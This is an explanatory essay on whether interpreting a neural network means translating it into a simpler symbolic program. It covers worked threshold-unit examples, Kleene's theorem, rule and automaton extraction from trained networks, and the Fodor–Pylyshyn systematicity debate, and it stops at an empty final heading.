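# Does interpreting a neural network require that it can be rewritten as a simpler program?

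## The argument, step by step, and the terms it uses

Interpretability research tries to explain how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. An automatic procedure, rather than a programmer, adjusts a network's internal numbers until its answers are good, and the engineers who ran the procedure usually cannot say how the network reached a particular answer. Some people think that if researchers could explain a network completely, they could also rewrite it as an ordinary computer program, which would mean the network was never needed.

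A neural network consists of many simple units with connections between them. Each connection has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight of the connection that carried it, adds up the products and applies a fixed rule to the total. Under the simplest rule, the unit outputs 1 (it "fires") if the total reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise. A unit's output is called its activation. Units are usually arranged in layers. The first layer holds the input, the last gives the output, and the units in between are called "hidden". An older name for such systems is "connectionist", because what they have learned is stored in the strengths of the connections.

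Training sets the weights, and the standard method is gradient descent. The weights start as random numbers. The network answers some examples, and a formula combines its errors into a single number, the loss L. Calculus then gives the slope ∂L/∂w for each weight w, which is the rate at which L would rise if w rose slightly. The procedure replaces each w with w − η·∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size, and repeats with more examples. Threshold units have no useful slope, so trained networks use rules whose output changes gradually. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, gives 4096 × 512 × 1024 as an example of the size one block of weights can have. That is just over two billion numbers, which nobody can read in raw form.

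A symbolic program is a computation written as explicit rules over named variables, such as "if the temperature is below 18, switch the heating on". A person who knows the language can in principle read it. In 1985 the philosopher John Haugeland named the tradition of building intelligence by writing such rules by hand "good old-fashioned AI", or GOFAI. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) contrasts symbolic systems, whose rules programmers write explicitly, with language models, which learn their algorithms in training and store them in no obvious place. A computer that simulates a network also runs a program, a short loop of multiplications and additions over a huge table of numbers, but it does not count as a symbolic program here because the entries in the table have no names or stated meanings.

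### The five steps

The argument runs as follows, roughly as people put it in a forum exchange of 2023.

1. To interpret a network is to find a simpler formal description of its computation.
2. A complete description of this kind could run in the network's place.
3. So a network that people can fully interpret is one they can rewrite as a readable program.
4. If people can write a program, they could have written it without training a network.
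5. So intelligence needs no network. It needs only hardware made of many simple units, and the transistors of an ordinary chip already meet that need.

The first three steps rest on what we can call the translation premise, which is that if people can interpret a network, they can translate it into a simpler formal computation, such as a symbolic program. Working researchers hold something close to it. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists the assumptions behind mechanistic interpretability, which looks inside networks for the mechanisms that produce their behaviour: networks hold intermediate results, called features, in their activations; successive layers combine the features in structured circuits; and together the circuits carry out algorithms that people can describe, at some level, in terms they understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy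 of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend a related hypothesis, that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract. Step 1 requires more than either, because the description must be both formal and simpler than the network.

Step 4 moves from the claim that a program exists to the claim that someone can find it. Step 5 generalises from particular networks to intelligence in general. It relies on the idea of a substrate, which is the machinery a computation runs on, as distinct from the computation itself. Brains and chips both consist of huge numbers of simple connected parts. According to the argument, this is a fact about their substrates, and the software running on them can take any form.

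### A network small enough to translate in full

One example is a network with two inputs, x and y, each of them 0 or 1. One hidden unit fires if x + y is at least 1. A second hidden unit fires if x + y is at least 2. The output unit subtracts the second activation from the first and fires if the difference is at least 1. Nine numbers define the network: six weights (five of them 1, the last −1) and three thresholds (1, 2 and 1). It needs no training and has only four possible input pairs.

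| x | y | First hidden unit | Second hidden unit | Difference | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first hidden unit fires exactly when "x or y" is true, and the second exactly when "x and y" is true. The output unit fires exactly when the first does and the second does not. That gives a program of three lines:

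- either = x or y
- both = x and y
- answer = either and not both

This means "x or y, but not both", which logicians call exclusive or. To carry out step 2, we can replace the second hidden unit with a line of code that returns 1 when x and y are both 1, and the output stays the same for all four inputs. If we replace all three units this way, only code remains. Steps 3 and 4 also seem unobjectionable for a network this small, since anyone who already knew what it was for could have written the three lines.

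A one-line program gives the same answers: "answer = x differs from y". It has the same function as the network, meaning the same output for every input. It does not have the same algorithm, because that would also require it to pass through corresponding intermediate steps, and nothing in the single line corresponds to the hidden units. Interference brings the difference out. Hold the second hidden unit at 0 and feed in 1 and 1. The difference is now 1 − 0 = 1, so the output unit fires, wrongly. Set "both" to false in the three-line program and it makes the same mistake, while the one-line program has no such variable to set. (Researchers have turned this kind of check into a formal test, causal abstraction.)

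Two networks can differ in the same way. Suppose one hidden unit fires if x − y is at least 1, another fires if y − x is at least 1, and the output fires if either hidden unit does. This network also computes exclusive or, but its algorithm is "x without y, or y without x", and it never computes whether both inputs are on. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers often look inside networks because a task usually has many possible solutions, and success at the task does not show which one a network uses.

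A description can be true without being the simpler description that step 1 requires. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that every network has one trivial explanation, the trace of its own computation on a given input. For the inputs 1 and 1, the trace is that the sum is 2, so both hidden units fire, the difference is 0, and the output unit does not fire. This is a formal proof that the answer is 0, and it follows the network's algorithm exactly. But it is no shorter than the computation it explains, and for a network with billions of weights it would help nobody. The usual measure of simplicity is description length, the size of the shortest statement of something in a given language. The choice of language matters because "x differs from y" is short only if the language has a word for "differs".

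A description can also be shorter if it is slightly wrong. "x or y" agrees with the network on three of the four inputs and fails when both are 1, so its fidelity, the share of inputs on which a translation gives the network's answer, is 75%. Even the exact three-line program is exact only for the four intended inputs. The network also fires on 0.5 and 0.5, since their sum is 1, but "0.5 or 0.5" has no meaning in ordinary logic.

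### Marr's three levels

The small network computes exclusive or, and it also subtracts one activation from another. Both descriptions are correct, at different levels. The usual scheme for such levels comes from the neuroscientist David Marr. It originally had four levels, which Marr and Poggio set out in their 1976 memo *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*: the nature of a computation, the algorithms that carry it out, the mechanisms an algorithm uses, and the hardware.

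The version in use today comes from Marr's book *Vision* (1982) and has three levels: what a system computes, the algorithm it uses, and the machinery that runs it. Marr's example is a cash register, summarized in the University of Edinburgh's course notes *Marr's Levels of Analysis*. At the computational level, the register does addition, and the theory of addition describes it: adding zero changes nothing, and the order of the items doesn't affect the total. At the algorithmic level, it adds the least significant digits first and carries when a sum exceeds 9. At the implementation level, it is wires and transistors. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) add in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* that a designer could have chosen binary or Roman numerals, which would need other algorithms, and that mechanical parts can carry out the same steps as silicon.

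The argument relies on being able to describe a computation separately from the mechanisms that run it, so it matters how much the levels of computation, algorithm and mechanism depend on each other. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, called them "nearly independent". In general, the problem determines the computation and the mechanisms depend on the available hardware, but the choice of algorithm depends on both the problem and the mechanisms. An algorithm that suits a network of weighted connections might therefore be awkward to write as lines of code.

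With neural networks it is also less obvious what the machinery is. Ku and colleagues put the artificial units and their circuits at the implementation level, but those units are simulated on a chip. In steps 1 to 3, the units and weights count as the machinery, and the algorithm has to be found at a level above them. According to step 5, the chip would have been enough to count as the machinery.

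A program can be the right account at the first level and the wrong one at the second. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that a symbolic system may correctly state the problem that people are solving, while mechanisms in the mind that are more like neural networks approximate that system very closely but not perfectly. Language models can differ greatly from the program that states their task. In experiments that Ku and colleagues describe, GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because the number 30 is more common in text. A short counting program states the task correctly, but it fails as a translation of GPT-4 because a translation has to reproduce the network's mistakes too.

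Whether two systems have "the same algorithm" can also depend on which details of their steps we ignore. Researchers who analyzed networks trained on modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock face) disagreed about what they had found. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) uses Marr's levels in hindsight to explain why. The circuits differ in detail but share one solution at a more abstract level.

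### Two senses of "reductionist"

People on both sides call interpretability reductionist, but they use the word in two senses, one about how parts relate to wholes and the other about how different domains of knowledge relate to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism in Biology* describes both as themes in the history of the life sciences.

In the parts sense, a reductionist explains a system by breaking it into parts and saying what each part does. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) objects to this approach, arguing that researchers should not expect to understand a large network neuron by neuron, just as meteorologists do not predict the weather by following every molecule. Williams and colleagues think the field can dismiss this objection. They argue that mechanisms sit inside larger mechanisms, and that someone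 looking for them need not treat the smallest as the most real.

In the other sense, to reduce something is to restate it in different terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* traces this sense to Otto Neurath and Rudolf Carnap, who in the 1930s described reduction as translation into one common language. It also sets out Ernest Nagel's later model, in which one theory reduces to another if its laws follow logically from the other's, together with "bridge laws" that connect the two vocabularies. The exclusive-or network fits this model. The bridge laws are statements such as "the second hidden unit fires if and only if x and y are both true", and the three-line program follows from them and the arithmetic of the units. For Nagel, though, the program reduces to the network, because the network is the more basic of the two. People who speak of reducing a network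 to a program mean the reverse, a move from the network to a more abstract description.

The five steps need this second sense, the upward restatement. Taking a network apart may help someone produce such a restatement, but it does not guarantee one. He and colleagues mention the worm *C. elegans*, for which biologists mapped every neuron and connection. The map alone was not enough to describe how the nervous system produces the worm's behaviour.

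### Which evidence bears on which step

Step 1 is a claim about what interpretability is, so we can check it against what researchers in the field do. The algorithms they have read out of trained weights since 2020 fit the claim. Methods that monitor or steer a network without translating it may be counterexamples.

Two bodies of work bear on step 2. Mathematical work going back to 1943 concerns which networks have exact equivalents among logical formulas, lists of rules and finite machines. In experimental work since 2021, researchers have been automatically recovering programs from small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and measuring the programs' fidelity.

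Step 3 adds the word "readable", so the length of the description matters. The relevant evidence is how much of a real language model anyone has put into readable form, and theoretical results on how long a complete description has to be.

The relevant facts for step 4 are whether people have found such programs by their own reasoning, or only after training had found them first. Step 5 depends on the other steps, and it also reopens a dispute among cognitive scientists in the late 1980s and early 1990s over whether a network is a rival to symbolic computation or just another way to implement it.

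## 1943 to 2018: networks rewritten as logic, rules and finite machines

Step 2 of the argument requires a description that could run in the network's place. Mathematicians proved between 1943 and 1951 that such a description always exists for networks of on-off units, but they did not determine how long it would be.

### A logic with time steps

McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, simplified the neuron so that they could describe brain activity in the notation of logic. They made five assumptions. A neuron either fires or it doesn't. It fires when a fixed number of its excitatory connections are active at about the same moment, whatever it did earlier. Signals are delayed only when they cross from one neuron to the next, so activity advances in equal steps. A single active inhibitory connection stops a neuron from firing. The connections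 between neurons never change.

These units are nearly the same as the threshold units in the exclusive-or network, except that an inhibitory connection there only subtracted 1 from the total. McCulloch and Pitts proved that either kind of inhibition can replace the other, though the new net may take a different number of steps.

Turning such a net into logic is mechanical. Suppose neuron D has a threshold of 2, one excitatory connection from each of A, B and C, and an inhibitory connection from E. D fires at step t exactly when at least two of A, B and C fired at step t − 1 and E did not:

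- D(t) = [(A and B) or (A and C) or (B and C)] at t − 1, and not E at t − 1

Every neuron gets a formula of this kind. If A is not an input neuron, we replace it with its own formula, shifted one step further back, and continue until only input neurons are left. In a net without loops, this process must end, leaving a formula made of "and", "or", "not" and time labels. McCulloch and Pitts also proved the converse, that a net can be built for any such formula, provided the formula is false when no input neuron has fired. The condition is needed because a neuron in this theory cannot fire without input.

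Their own worked example is an illusion of touch. If something cold touches the skin for a moment, the person feels heat. If it stays longer, the person feels cold. With "hot" and "cold" for the two receptors in the skin, the requirements are:

- feels heat (t) = hot (t − 1), or [cold (t − 3) and not cold (t − 2)]
- feels cold (t) = cold (t − 2) and cold (t − 1)

The net has six neurons: the two receptors, one neuron for each sensation, and two in between. One of the neurons in between repeats the cold receptor's signal one step later. The other fires if that delayed signal arrives when the cold receptor has stopped firing, which means the cold has just stopped. The table shows how the net responds to a touch that lasts one step and a touch that lasts two.

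| Step | Short touch: cold receptor | Feels heat | Feels cold | Longer touch: cold receptor | Feels heat | Feels cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

McCulloch and Pitts describe the longer touch as producing only a sensation of cold, but by their formula the heat neuron also fires, two steps after the cold one, as the last row shows. This is much easier to spot in a formula than in a wiring diagram, which is a reason to translate networks.

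Real neurons change with use. To account for learning, McCulloch and Pitts substituted an imaginary net of unchanging neurons, with loops in place of the connections that had grown stronger, but they cautioned that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation". The imaginary net has the same function as the real one but uses a different algorithm. They also pointed out that indefinitely many nets satisfy any given formula, so nobody can identify the net that produced a behaviour from the behaviour alone.

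### Kleene's theorem

Loops make the logic harder because a signal can circulate in them forever. Whether a neuron fires now may depend on something that happened arbitrarily long ago, so the substitution never gets back to the inputs. McCulloch and Pitts also had a theory for nets with loops, but the mathematician Stephen Kleene found that part of their paper "obscure" and started again. In *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata*, a RAND Corporation research memorandum published in a book in 1956, Kleene (1951) asked which patterns a net can detect in its input history. A net detects a pattern if a chosen neuron fires when the pattern has occurred and not otherwise.

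Kleene's answer starts with patterns of a fixed length and combines them by three operations, which allow either of two patterns, place one pattern directly after another, or repeat a pattern any number of times. For every pattern built this way, there is a net that detects it. No net can detect any other pattern, and neither can any other machine with a finite number of states. Today a set of strings is called a language, and the languages that Kleene's operations produce are called regular languages. A machine of this kind is called a finite automaton, and it consists of a list of states, a table that gives the next state for each current state and input symbol, and a mark on the states that count as "yes".

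One of Kleene's examples is the event that an input neuron has fired an odd number of times. Its automaton has two states, "even" and "odd". A 1 switches the state and a 0 leaves it unchanged. Kleene's proof converts an automaton into a pattern by cutting each path through the states wherever it returns to a chosen state. Here, a path that starts and ends in "even" breaks into pieces, each either a single 0, or a 1 followed by any number of 0s and another 1. To end in "odd", the path needs another 1 and then any number of 0s. In modern notation, with a star for "any number of times" and a bar for "or", the pattern is `(0|10*1)*10*`. This expression is equivalent to the two-state automaton, though most people would prefer the automaton written as a table.

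### Existence and length

For nets of on-off units, then, step 2 is a theorem. Step 1 requires a description that is also simpler than the network, which Kleene's result does not guarantee. A net of n on-off units has 2ⁿ possible patterns of activity, and the automaton may need a separate state for each. A net of 300 units has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible patterns, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, usually estimated at roughly 10⁸⁰.

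That figure is an upper limit. Many nets need far fewer states, but some need them all. One example is a chain of 300 units in which each unit repeats the previous unit's signal one step later, so that the last unit outputs whatever went in 300 steps ago. An automaton that does the same job needs a different state for each of the 2³⁰⁰ possible sequences of the last 300 inputs, because any difference between two sequences will eventually show up in the output. The length of a network's translation can therefore depend on the formal language used. This network is far too long to write out as an automaton, but in the notation of McCulloch and Pitts it takes one line, "output (t) = input (t − 300)".

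Kleene considered an event that depends on two input neurons over three steps, so its table has six entries. His standard construction treats every acceptable table separately and needs 40 conjunctions of six terms each, but a formula with three terms describes the same event. He also remarked that the expressions his proof produces are usually much more complicated than necessary, and that nobody had yet studied how to simplify them systematically.

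Networks can be wasteful too. Kleene calculated that in a net without loops, a chain of 1.5 × 10¹² neurons would have to carry the signal if something that happened to a person at the age of 10 were to affect behaviour at 60. He imagined a man who burns his hand on a stove on Monday, and who then needs one net to keep him away from it on Tuesday and a partly different one on Wednesday. A loop can hold the same information in a few neurons. (General proofs about how long a description must be came much later.)

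### Von Neumann's doubt

The mathematician John von Neumann gave the best early statement of the problem of length in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture delivered at the Hixon Symposium in September 1948 and published in 1951. He took the result of McCulloch and Pitts to mean that a finite network can produce any behaviour that people can describe completely and unambiguously in words, and he considered the converse obvious. Together, these claims seem to support the translation premise, but he went on to ask whether people could, in practice, put every behaviour into words.

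Von Neumann's example was seeing. It is easy to describe how an organism might recognise any triangle with straight sides. But people also recognise triangles with curved sides, triangles with gaps in the outline, and triangles suggested only by shading. Each addition makes the description longer, and the boundary of the category stays vague. Recognising triangles is a small part of the ability to see that two shapes are alike, which is itself a tiny part of analogy in general. Von Neumann saw no basis for saying whether a full account would fill thousands of volumes, or millions, or more than anyone could write. He thought it possible that "the connection pattern of the visual brain itself is the simplest logical expression" of visual likeness. A logical description may be shorter than the network in simple cases but longer in very complicated ones.

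He offered this as a conjecture, supported only by a remark that some results in modern logic pointed the same way. It doesn't affect step 2, since he never doubted that a description exists, but it casts doubt on the word "simpler" in step 1 and the word "readable" in step 3. Another notation might avoid the problem, as it does for the chain of 300 units. He partly saw this himself, since he was comparing the brain with descriptions in the usual literary or logical style. He still believed that understanding the nervous system would take a new logical theory, though he suspected that logic would have to become more like neurology, rather than neurology more like logic.

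McCulloch, who was in the audience, said in the discussion printed with *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* that he envied von Neumann for working on machines that came with a blueprint. A psychiatrist, he said, was more like someone faced with an enemy's machine. He said that none of the theories explained how the brain carries out a particular operation, and that this required the wiring diagram. Unlike McCulloch, people who study trained networks have the complete wiring diagram, with a number on every connection, and can start translating it at once.

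### Rules from a trained network

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, extracted rules from neural networks for two problems in molecular biology. The first was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA that start a gene's expression. The second was to find splice junctions, the boundaries between the DNA that a cell keeps when it makes a protein and the DNA that it cuts out.

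For the promoters, they began with 14 rules from the biological literature and built a network whose units and strong connections matched the rules. They added weak connections in case other parts of the sequence mattered, then trained the network on 106 examples, half of them promoters. The 14 rules alone had recognised none of the promoters.

The obvious way to get rules back out is to search, at each unit, for every set of incoming connections whose weights together exceed the threshold. Each set becomes a rule. But the number of possible sets doubles with every extra connection, so the search has to stop early. Even then, Towell and Shavlik's version, called SUBSET, produced 322 rules for promoters and 364 for splice junctions.

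They noticed that many of the rules were variations on a theme. If a unit needs any three of four conditions, SUBSET lists each combination as a rule of its own, when one line would do: "if 3 of {B, C, D, not E} then A". So they wrote a second method that looks for rules of this M-of-N form directly. For each unit it does the following:

1. Group the incoming connections that have similar weights.
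2. Give every connection in a group the group's average weight.
3. Drop the groups that never decide whether the unit fires.
4. Retrain the thresholds, with the weights held fixed.
5. Write down one rule for the unit.
6. Simplify the rule where possible.

In their example, a unit's seven incoming connections are grouped into three heavy ones, with an average weight of 6.1, and four light ones, with an average of 1.1. One heavy connection plus all four light ones totals 10.5, while two heavy ones total 12.2. The unit's threshold lies between these totals, so the light connections never affect the result and can be removed. The unit therefore turns on whenever at least two of the three heavy connections are active.

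The M-of-N rules matched the network's answer on 99% of the training examples for promoters and 93% of those for splice junctions. SUBSET's rules did so on 87% and 86%. On examples not seen in training, the M-of-N rules were about as accurate as the network. The researchers ended up with fewer rules than they had started with, and for promoters those rules replaced a network of 3,000 connections.

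In the same results, on the training examples that the network got wrong, the M-of-N rules gave the network's answer only 10% of the time for promoters and 31% for splice junctions. This barely affects the overall fidelity, because the network got few training examples wrong. But it means the rules captured what the network had learned about DNA and mostly left out its mistakes. That would suit a biologist, but someone trying to predict this particular network's behavior especially needs to know its mistakes.

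The method also relies on conditions that can't usually be taken for granted. It assumes that every unit is either almost fully on or almost fully off, and that training does not change what a unit represents. The extracted rules use the names that people gave the units before training. Towell and Shavlik called extraction from an arbitrary network "extremely difficult", and they saw no way to limit how the rules might differ from the network except by copying each unit with all its connections.

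The promoter problem is an awkward case for step 4. The final rules were short and readable, so in principle a biologist could have written them. But the rules drawn from biologists' knowledge recognised no promoters, and it took training to repair them. The training did not always have to involve a network. C4.5, a program that learns decision trees from examples, did as well as the M-of-N rules on splice junctions, though it did significantly worse on promoters.

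### Automata from recurrent networks

Those networks took in a whole stretch of DNA at once. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and feeds its hidden activations back in as extra inputs at the next step. These activations hold everything the network retains about earlier symbols, so they serve the same role as an automaton's state.

Between 1992 and 1996, C. Lee Giles, Christian Omlin and colleagues developed a procedure for extracting an automaton from a recurrent neural network. They trained a network to accept the strings of some language and reject all others. Then they divided the range of each hidden unit into a few equal intervals, which split the space of hidden states into cells. Starting from the network's initial state, they fed in strings in order of length, recorded which cell the network entered after each symbol, and stopped following a path when it returned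 to a cell they had already seen. Each recorded cell became a state of the automaton, and each recorded move became a transition. The last step, called minimisation, merged states if every further input would lead to the same accept or reject decision from each of them.

The exclusive-or network can illustrate this. With feedback, it computes parity, which is whether the number of 1s so far is odd. Its two hidden units still compute "or" and "and", but their inputs are now the current symbol and the previous difference between the two activations. The output is "yes" when the new difference is 1. In a trained version, the activations would be numbers such as 0.04 and 0.97, so we split each unit's range at 0.5. This gives four cells, of which the network visits three.

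| Cell (first unit, second unit) | Answer | Next cell after a 0 | Next cell after a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low (start) | no | low, low | high, low |
| high, low | yes | high, low | high, high |
| high, high | no | low, low | high, low |

The cells "low, low" and "high, high" give the same answer and lead to the same next cells, so minimisation merges them. That leaves two states, Kleene's "even" and "odd". The automaton computes the same function as the network, but its algorithm is slightly different. After an even number of 1s, the network is in one of two conditions, depending on whether the last symbol was a 1, while the automaton has a single state for both.

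Trained networks often performed well enough to make extracting an automaton worthwhile. In *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, Watrous and Kuhn trained networks that correctly recognised strings of any length in some simple languages, and they also gave a method for extracting the automaton. In *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata*, networks trained only on short strings often classified every test string correctly at lengths of up to 1,000.

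### Kolen's objection

In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen (1993) argued that these methods can return "illusory finite state descriptions" and cited the work of Giles and colleagues as an example. His two reasons concerned the observer's measurements and the network's sensitivity to small differences.

The parity network shows how measurement can go wrong. Suppose the observer divides only the first unit's range into two cells, "low" and "high", and ignores the second unit. From the start, a 0 leads to "low" and a 1 leads to "high". The network first reaches "high" with the second unit off, and from there both a 0 and a 1 lead to "high" again. The procedure has now visited every cell, so it stops. It has produced a two-state automaton that accepts any string with at least one 1. This is a regular language, but not the one the network recognizes. The correct automaton also has two states, so the size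 of the result doesn't reveal the error.

Testing exposes the false automaton, which disagrees with the network on three of the eight strings of length 3 (011, 101 and 110). Its fidelity is therefore 62.5% at that length, and it falls towards 50% for longer strings. However, such tests do not always single out one automaton. Omlin and Giles reported in 1996 that their procedure could extract several different automata from one network, all consistent with the training strings, and they proposed a rule of thumb for choosing among them.

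Sensitivity to small differences is a worse problem. Suppose a unit has an activation between 0 and 1 that doubles at each step and loses any whole-number part, so 0.3 becomes 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. The unit outputs "yes" when its activation is 0.5 or more. Two activations that differ by a millionth are more than half the range apart after 19 steps. If we divide the range into 1,024 equal cells, knowing which cell the activation is in determines the current output and the next nine, but not the one after that. Halving the cells determines one more output. Each finer division gives a larger finite machine, but none describes the unit correctly.

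How much this damages extraction depends on the network. If its hidden states form a few tight clusters, as in the parity example, any division that keeps the clusters apart gives the same automaton after minimisation, so the automaton seems to be a property of the network. Das and Mozer observed that a network's continuous states are a poor match for an automaton's discrete states. They built a system called DOLCE that changes the network to make translation easier, by pulling its hidden states into clusters during training.

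Other networks have no equivalent finite automaton. In *Representation Beyond Finite States*, Wiles, Blair and Bodén showed that recurrent networks can learn to process languages that are not regular. The standard example is a run of a's followed by equally many b's, which requires a count with no upper limit. Kleene's theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns units with a finite number of states, and an activation that can take any value between 0 and 1 has infinitely many. On a real computer the number is finite, but 300 activations stored in 32 bits each allow 2⁹⁶⁰⁰ combinations, so the limit makes little difference to anyone trying to translate the network into an automaton.

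### Extraction by asking questions

The most effective way to decide where to cut was to use the network's own behaviour. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017), which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav presented at a conference in 2018, adapted a procedure that Dana Angluin had published in 1987. Her procedure learns a regular language by asking a teacher whether particular strings are in the language and whether a proposed automaton is correct, and if not, where it fails. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav used the trained network as the teacher.

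For the parity network, five strings are enough to produce the right guess. The network rejects the empty string and 0, accepts 1 and 10, and rejects 11. So a 0 at the start leaves the state unchanged, a 1 leads to a second state, another 0 keeps it there, and another 1 returns it to the first. The careless division of cells went wrong because the procedure never checked whether the network accepts 11.

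Running a network on a string shows how it classifies that string, but does not establish that an automaton matches the network on every string. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav therefore compared the learner's current automaton with a coarse division of the network's hidden states. When the two conflict on a string, running the network on that string shows which is wrong. If the automaton is wrong, the string goes back to the learner as a counterexample. If the division is too coarse, the procedure refines it only where the conflict arose. Kolen's worry about arbitrary cuts applies much less here, because the cuts only help to search for errors and the automaton is built from the network's classifications. However, the automaton may share nothing with the network's internal steps. The automaton for the parity network, for example, contains nothing that corresponds to the network's three cells.

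The researchers applied the method to networks with perfect test scores and found counterexamples, strings that those networks classified wrongly. Testing can miss such errors because a test set covers only a sample of the possible strings. An automaton gives an answer for every string, so a person can compare it with the intended rule and see where the two differ. This comparison exposes the network's mistakes only if the translation reproduces them, which Towell and Shavlik's rules mostly failed to do.

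Since then, language models have moved from recurrent networks to transformers, which use all the earlier positions at every step instead of passing a single hidden state from one symbol to the next. Transformers therefore have no obvious set of states to divide into cells. Much of the work up to 2025 and 2026 has switched to programming languages whose operations resemble those of a transformer, though it has so far recovered programs only from small models. Exact conversions are also possible, for example into a decision tree, but the tree can be very large. Researchers still judge the results much as Towell and Shavlik did in 1993, by their fidelity to the network and by whether a person can read them.

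## 1976 to 1990: whether a network is only the machinery that runs symbols

Kleene's automata and Towell and Shavlik's rules were translations of particular networks. From the 1970s on, cognitive scientists debated the more general claim that anything intelligent must process symbols at some level. If so, every intelligent network is only the machinery that runs a symbolic program, like the wires in Marr's cash register, and someone could in principle find that program.

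### The physical symbol system hypothesis

The standard statement of this claim is in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon's 1975 Turing Award lecture, published in 1976. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that holds a collection of expressions and has processes that create, copy, change and destroy them. An expression is a structure made of symbols, and a symbol is a physical pattern, such as a mark on paper or a set of voltages. Expressions can stand for other things, and some are instructions the machine can carry out. An ordinary computer is one example. Their hypothesis is that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action".

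"Sufficient" means that people can organise any large enough symbol system so that it acts intelligently. This is most of step 5, since it implies that intelligence needs no network. "Necessary" means that any system with general intelligence will prove on analysis to be a symbol system. This goes further than the translation premise, which covers only networks that people can interpret, because it implies that a generally intelligent network contains symbols even if nobody has interpreted it.

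Newell and Simon offered the hypothesis as an empirical claim, like the doctrine that all living things are made of cells. As evidence, they cited the record of AI programs and of programs that simulated human problem solving, and the lack of any specific rival account. Even if they were right, steps 3 and 4 would not follow. A symbol in a network could be a pattern across thousands of units, and there could be far too many expressions for anyone to read, let alone write.

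### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

By the mid-1980s, researchers could train networks with hidden units, and many presented these networks as models of the mind that did without symbolic expressions. The best-known reply came in 1988 from Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They agreed with the connectionists that the mind has internal states that represent the world, but disagreed about how those states relate to each other.

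Their simplest example is the inference from "A and B" to "A". A connectionist machine might have a node labelled "A and B" connected to another labelled "A", so that exciting the first excites the second. A "classical" machine, their word for a symbolic one, writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears, it writes P. The written expression "A and B" has "A" as a physical part, and the machine's rule applies because of the expression's structure. The "A and B" node has no such part. Only its label contains "A", and the label is there for the reader, so swapping all the labels would not change how the network runs.

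Fodor and Pylyshyn then argued that only the classical machine explains a fact about minds that they called systematicity. Any native English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Someone learning from a phrase book, by contrast, can memorise any phrase without learning the others. If the two sentences are built from the same parts by the same rules, anyone who has mastered those parts and rules can say both. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the same is true of thought. People who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, so the two thoughts must share parts too.

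The argument also applies to inference. The classical rule that infers P from "P and Q" works for a premise of any length. In the network, each premise has its own node and connections, and nothing about a network as such prevents the inference from working for some premises and failing for others. It would be just as easy to build a mind that simplifies premises with one, three or five parts but not those with two, four or six, or one that simplifies only the premises it acquired on a particular day of the week, but such minds do not seem to exist.

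A connectionist could answer that networks in the brain simply have both nodes whenever they have one. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that this only restates the fact to be explained. Something has to ensure that the nodes come in pairs, and the only mechanism known to do so was a classical architecture. *Systematicity redux*, a later defence of the argument, calls the system of structured mental expressions a language of thought. It argues that connectionism is inadequate as a theory of the mind if it cannot explain systematicity, and is no alternative to a language of thought if it explains systematicity by implementing one.

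Fodor and Pylyshyn did not object to treating a network as an implementation of a symbolic system. They quoted two leading connectionists, David Rumelhart and James McClelland, who accepted that threshold units can be assembled into a machine that does everything a Turing machine does, within the limits of finite hardware. On this view, steps 1 and 2 hold for any network that thinks as people do, because an exact symbolic account exists at a level above the network. Step 5 also holds, because the network is only one possible substrate.

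Fodor and Pylyshyn were more careful about rules than their critics often assumed. They held that a classical machine must contain its data explicitly, as structured expressions that physically exist, but that its rules can be implicit. An engineer can wire the whole program into the circuits instead of storing it as written instructions. So even if they are right, someone who examines a systematic network should expect to find structured data but may have to work out the rules from the wiring. Step 4 requires that a person could have written those rules without the network, and they did not claim this.

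Much of the argument depends on what networks can represent. Chater and Oaksford (1990) objected in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* that connectionists had been trying for years to represent structure in networks, so structured representation could not be what divided the two camps. The "A and B" network has one node for each whole proposition, and its lack of structure may be due more to that design than to networks in general.

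### The hundred-step argument

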